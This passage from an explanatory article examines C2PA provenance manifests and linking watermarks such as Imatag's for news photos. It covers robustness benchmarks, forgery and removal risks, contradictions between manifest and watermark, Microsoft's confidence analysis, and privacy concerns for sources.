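A missing manifest currently proves nothing about an image, since more than 99% of the news images in IPTC's November sample lacked one. IPTC hopes that the absence of C2PA metadata will one day be enough to suggest that an image might not be trustworthy. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) argues that signed metadata can't effectively deter people from removing it until checkers treat its absence as suspicious. But Microsoft's report warns that such suspicion could discredit genuine material, such as footage of human rights abuses from people without provenance tools.

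### Why does C2PA insist on a hard binding?

C2PA requires every manifest to have a hard binding. A soft binding, such as a watermark that ties the manifest to the picture, can't replace it, even though a watermark can survive handling that destroys the manifest.

The hard binding reveals any change to the protected data, but a robust watermark has to tolerate changes. If someone uses an AI editor to add a floating car to the picture of the flooded street, the watermark may well survive and lead the reader to the record of the original picture, which has no car.

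Watermark matches can also be wrong, because detection is statistical. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, aimed for a false alarm on 1% of unmarked images. False alarms matter less for a linking watermark, because they must also produce a registered identifier to cause a wrong match. If a repository held a million images under 40-bit identifiers, a random identifier would match one of them about once in 1.1 million tries.

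Deliberately copying a watermark from one picture to another is the greater danger. Microsoft's report describes this as difficult but possible, especially with machine learning. C2PA therefore wants a person or a fingerprint comparison to check each match.

Imatag's position is compatible with all this. The case for hard bindings counts against replacing C2PA with watermarks, which the company hasn't proposed.

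### Who can read the watermark?

Anyone can check a C2PA signature with the signer's public key, and having that key doesn't help them forge a signature. Commercial watermarks don't currently separate checking from forging in this way, so a company that published its detector would make its watermark less secure.

In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) found no existing watermarking scheme that survives ordinary processing, resists forgery and can be read by anyone. Several of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which makes SynthID. C2PA metadata resists forgery and anyone can check it, but it doesn't survive processing.

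They do prove that such a watermark is possible in principle. The software would compute a fingerprint of the picture, sign it, and hide the fingerprint and signature in the pixels. A checker would read them back, verify the signature with the public key, and compare the fingerprint with the picture. A watermark copied from another image would fail the comparison.

The design isn't practical yet because attackers can make different pictures produce matching fingerprints with current models. Size is also a problem because the signature type that C2PA recommends for its usual keys takes 512 bits, at least five times the typical watermark payload.

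Imatag's best reply is that the manifest repository can hold the signature and the fingerprint, so a linking watermark only has to survive and give the right identifier. This arrangement deals with forgery fairly well, but it doesn't make the watermark publicly readable. If Imatag shut its detector down, AFP might be unable to read the marks in its own photos.

Imatag has a good security reason to limit access to its detector. Microsoft's report advises against opening a detector to the public without extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, because attackers can learn from its results. IPTC considers secrecy unavoidable and warns that Adobe's TrustMark, whose specification is open, can protect only against accidental loss. Restricted access probably suits a news agency with a contract, but it suits an open standard much less well because ordinary readers also need to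 check pictures.

Another problem is that general-purpose checkers must contact every watermark supplier on C2PA's list. The Content Authenticity Initiative describes a solution that Adobe and Digimarc have demonstrated. They add a second watermark, made with TrustMark, that identifies which supplier's detector to use. Imatag could adopt this method without publishing its detector. However, the second watermark would be easier to remove than the one it identifies, and IPTC notes that the method isn't yet part of the C2PA specification.

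### How robust are current watermarks?

Recent tests support Imatag's claim that watermarks can survive ordinary handling, at least for the best research methods. Lee and Cho tested eight such methods against AI editing, which can redraw much of a picture. They used five AI tools to make everyday changes, such as swapping an object or the background, with 500 edits for each combination of watermark and tool at the main settings. The detectors found seven of the watermarks in at least 98.6% of the edited images, but found the eighth, Tree-Ring, in only 63% to 80%, depending on the tool.

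The differences grew when the researchers processed the edited images further, for example with JPEG compression or blurring. Four methods stayed above 99% on average, three fell to between 80% and 97%, and Tree-Ring fell to between 36% and 47%. In a separate test with five edits in a row, the detectors still found five of the watermarks every time. The signal had weakened in at least four of those five, so a watermark can be detected every time and still be closer to failing.

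Detecting a watermark is also easier than reading an identifier from it. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) put Meta's Pixel Seal watermark into 500 AI images and tested it against JPEG compression, a light crop and a simulated screenshot. Every watermark remained detectable, but in the worst case the software read only 90% of the 256 bits correctly. That is ample for a label, but an identifier with about 25 wrong bits is useless unless the payload includes enough error correction, which leaves fewer bits for the identifier. Detection rates may therefore overstate how well a linking watermark would work.

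*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of the recent benchmarks, tested 32 watermarking methods against 34 kinds of processing and attack, producing more than 2.8 million images. Some methods that withstood standard distortions were highly vulnerable to having another watermark written over them. This could happen without bad intent if a camera maker, a news agency and a publisher each add their own watermark.

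Neither Lee and Cho nor Nemecek and colleagues tested Imatag's watermark, and no independent test of it seems to be public. Results for other methods don't easily apply to it, because the methods in Lee and Cho's study work through an image generator's internal representation of a picture, whereas Imatag marked AFP's finished photographs. On robustness, Imatag has still offered little beyond its own description of the watermark as "extremely robust". It could offer better evidence by giving outside researchers its embedding software and access to a detector.

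In its report, Microsoft expects sophisticated attackers to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Imatag could answer that accidental removal is the main problem, as Guinard argues in the Content Authenticity Initiative's interview.

Susser and colleagues distinguish marks that identify AI content, which should be hard to remove, from traditional marks of authenticity, which should be hard to forge. Someone who removes AFP's watermark from a genuine photo loses AFP's support for it, so there is little reason to remove it except to use the photo without paying. But someone passing off an AI image as a photograph has a strong reason to remove its label. Removal attacks therefore seem a much more serious objection to watermarks on AI images than to those on news photos.

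### What if the manifest and the watermark disagree?

Nemecek and colleagues' main finding is that an image can pass both checks while the results contradict each other. They produced AI images whose valid manifests described only human editing, while the pixels still contained a watermark identifying them as AI-generated. Content Credentials Verify, a public checking tool that doesn't look for watermarks, displayed one of these images as human-edited. It warned only that it didn't recognise the signer, because the researchers had issued their own certificate.

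The proposed remedy is to run both checks and compare the results:

| C2PA manifest | AI watermark | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None or invalid | Not found | No evidence of origin |
| None or invalid | Found | Evidence of AI origin, without details |
| Valid | Not found | Only the manifest to go on |
| Valid, discloses AI | Found | The two agree |
| Valid, doesn't disclose AI | Found | Contradiction |

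Nemecek and colleagues tried this on 3,500 images, made as seven versions of the same 500 pictures. The method classified all of them correctly, including 2,000 with a contradiction. The perfect score isn't very informative, though, because the researchers used a single strong watermark, knew which payload to look for, and controlled both the signing and the detection. The comparison is easy once a checker has both results, but a weaker watermark might not survive, and then nothing would contradict the false manifest.

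The researchers also write that the standard doesn't oblige signers to disclose AI generation. C2PA's guidance is stricter, because software that creates an image has to record what type of source the image came from. But a valid signature doesn't show that the signer followed this rule.

The study supports Imatag's general argument, since only the watermark exposed the false manifests. But adding a watermark isn't enough if nobody compares it with the manifest.

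Even then, a contradiction doesn't prove fraud. Microsoft's report describes an attacker who makes a trivial change to a genuine photo with an AI tool, and the tool marks the result. A checker that reads only a label may call the whole picture AI-generated. If the watermark leads to a manifest, the checker can show the original and the part that changed. This helps Imatag's case because it favours watermarks that link to a manifest over the labels that OpenAI and others use.

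### Which results deserve high confidence?

Microsoft's report also works out when a checker should trust a match. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so it isn't a neutral judge of the standard. The report assumes that an image was made and signed on a secure online service, with a watermark and a fingerprint that both lead to a stored manifest. The checker tries the attached manifest, then the watermark, then the fingerprint. Each check can fail in several ways, and the report lists 60 combinations of results.

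Only 20 of these justify high confidence. In 16 of them, the file still has its manifest and the hard binding matches, so the checker doesn't need the watermark. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hard binding does match the file. A fingerprint match alone never justifies high confidence.

This is a serious problem for Imatag. The news site in the flooded-street example re-encoded the picture, so the hard binding in the recovered manifest can't match the reader's copy. Under Microsoft's scheme, that result gets low confidence. A watermark can lead to high confidence only when someone has removed or replaced the manifest without changing the data that the hash covers. Imatag's argument relies mainly on the much more common case of software re-encoding the image.

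Microsoft recommends that public checkers consider showing only high-confidence results and that investigators get access to the rest. A checker limited to high-confidence results would show an ordinary reader nothing about the flooded-street picture, even if the watermark worked perfectly.

Imatag could reply that low confidence here means only that software can't rule out a meaningful change. A person comparing the original with the copy often can, and AFP's process relies on this comparison. Microsoft's report also accepts that manual review can raise confidence in a possible match. The report's caution seems right for an automatic badge of authenticity, but too strict for a page that shows both pictures and explains that they may differ. Still, the analysis suggests that watermark recovery is better suited to helping investigators than to giving the public a quick verdict.

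### Faulty signatures and exposed sources

A watermark can't correct a false record. In September 2025, Nikon suspended C2PA signing on its Z6 III camera because a fault let the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken. C2PA acknowledges that misuse of a signing system can produce manifests that are valid under the specification but give a false origin. If a repository stored such a manifest, a watermark would lead readers to it as reliably as to a true one.

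This is hard to prevent in cameras, because they often sign pictures offline and their owners control the hardware. Microsoft concludes in its report that a conventional offline camera can't support high-confidence results, and calls for protected hardware inside the device. Imatag could reply that the repository's operator can add a warning to a stored record once a fault is discovered, which nobody can do to the copies already attached to files. But the warning helps only readers who check the repository, and they have little reason to check it if their file's manifest appears valid.

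Privacy is a more direct objection to watermarks, because a durable mark is hard even for its owner to remove. IPTC advises publishers to protect sources by deleting all earlier C2PA metadata and signing a new manifest with only the details they are willing to vouch for. But if the photographer's camera or editing software had already added a linking watermark, that watermark could still lead to the fuller manifest the publisher meant to withhold. C2PA warns of this risk and recommends letting creators redact stored manifests or decide which ones the public can search.

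Imatag endorsed privacy and control for creators in general terms in its October 2025 statement. It could add that an identifier contains no personal details, and that an agency with its own database, like AFP, can decide who sees the record.

The person checking a picture needs privacy too. C2PA recommends that the user's own device read the watermark, so that the picture never goes to the lookup service. That is difficult with a secret detector, because if it has to stay on the supplier's server, a journalist must send a sensitive picture there to check it.

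Control over the repository also doesn't help someone whom the watermark is meant to identify. If an employee exposes wrongdoing by giving a newspaper an image marked by Imatag's leak-tracing service, the published copy could identify the employee, even if the newspaper removed all the metadata to protect its source.
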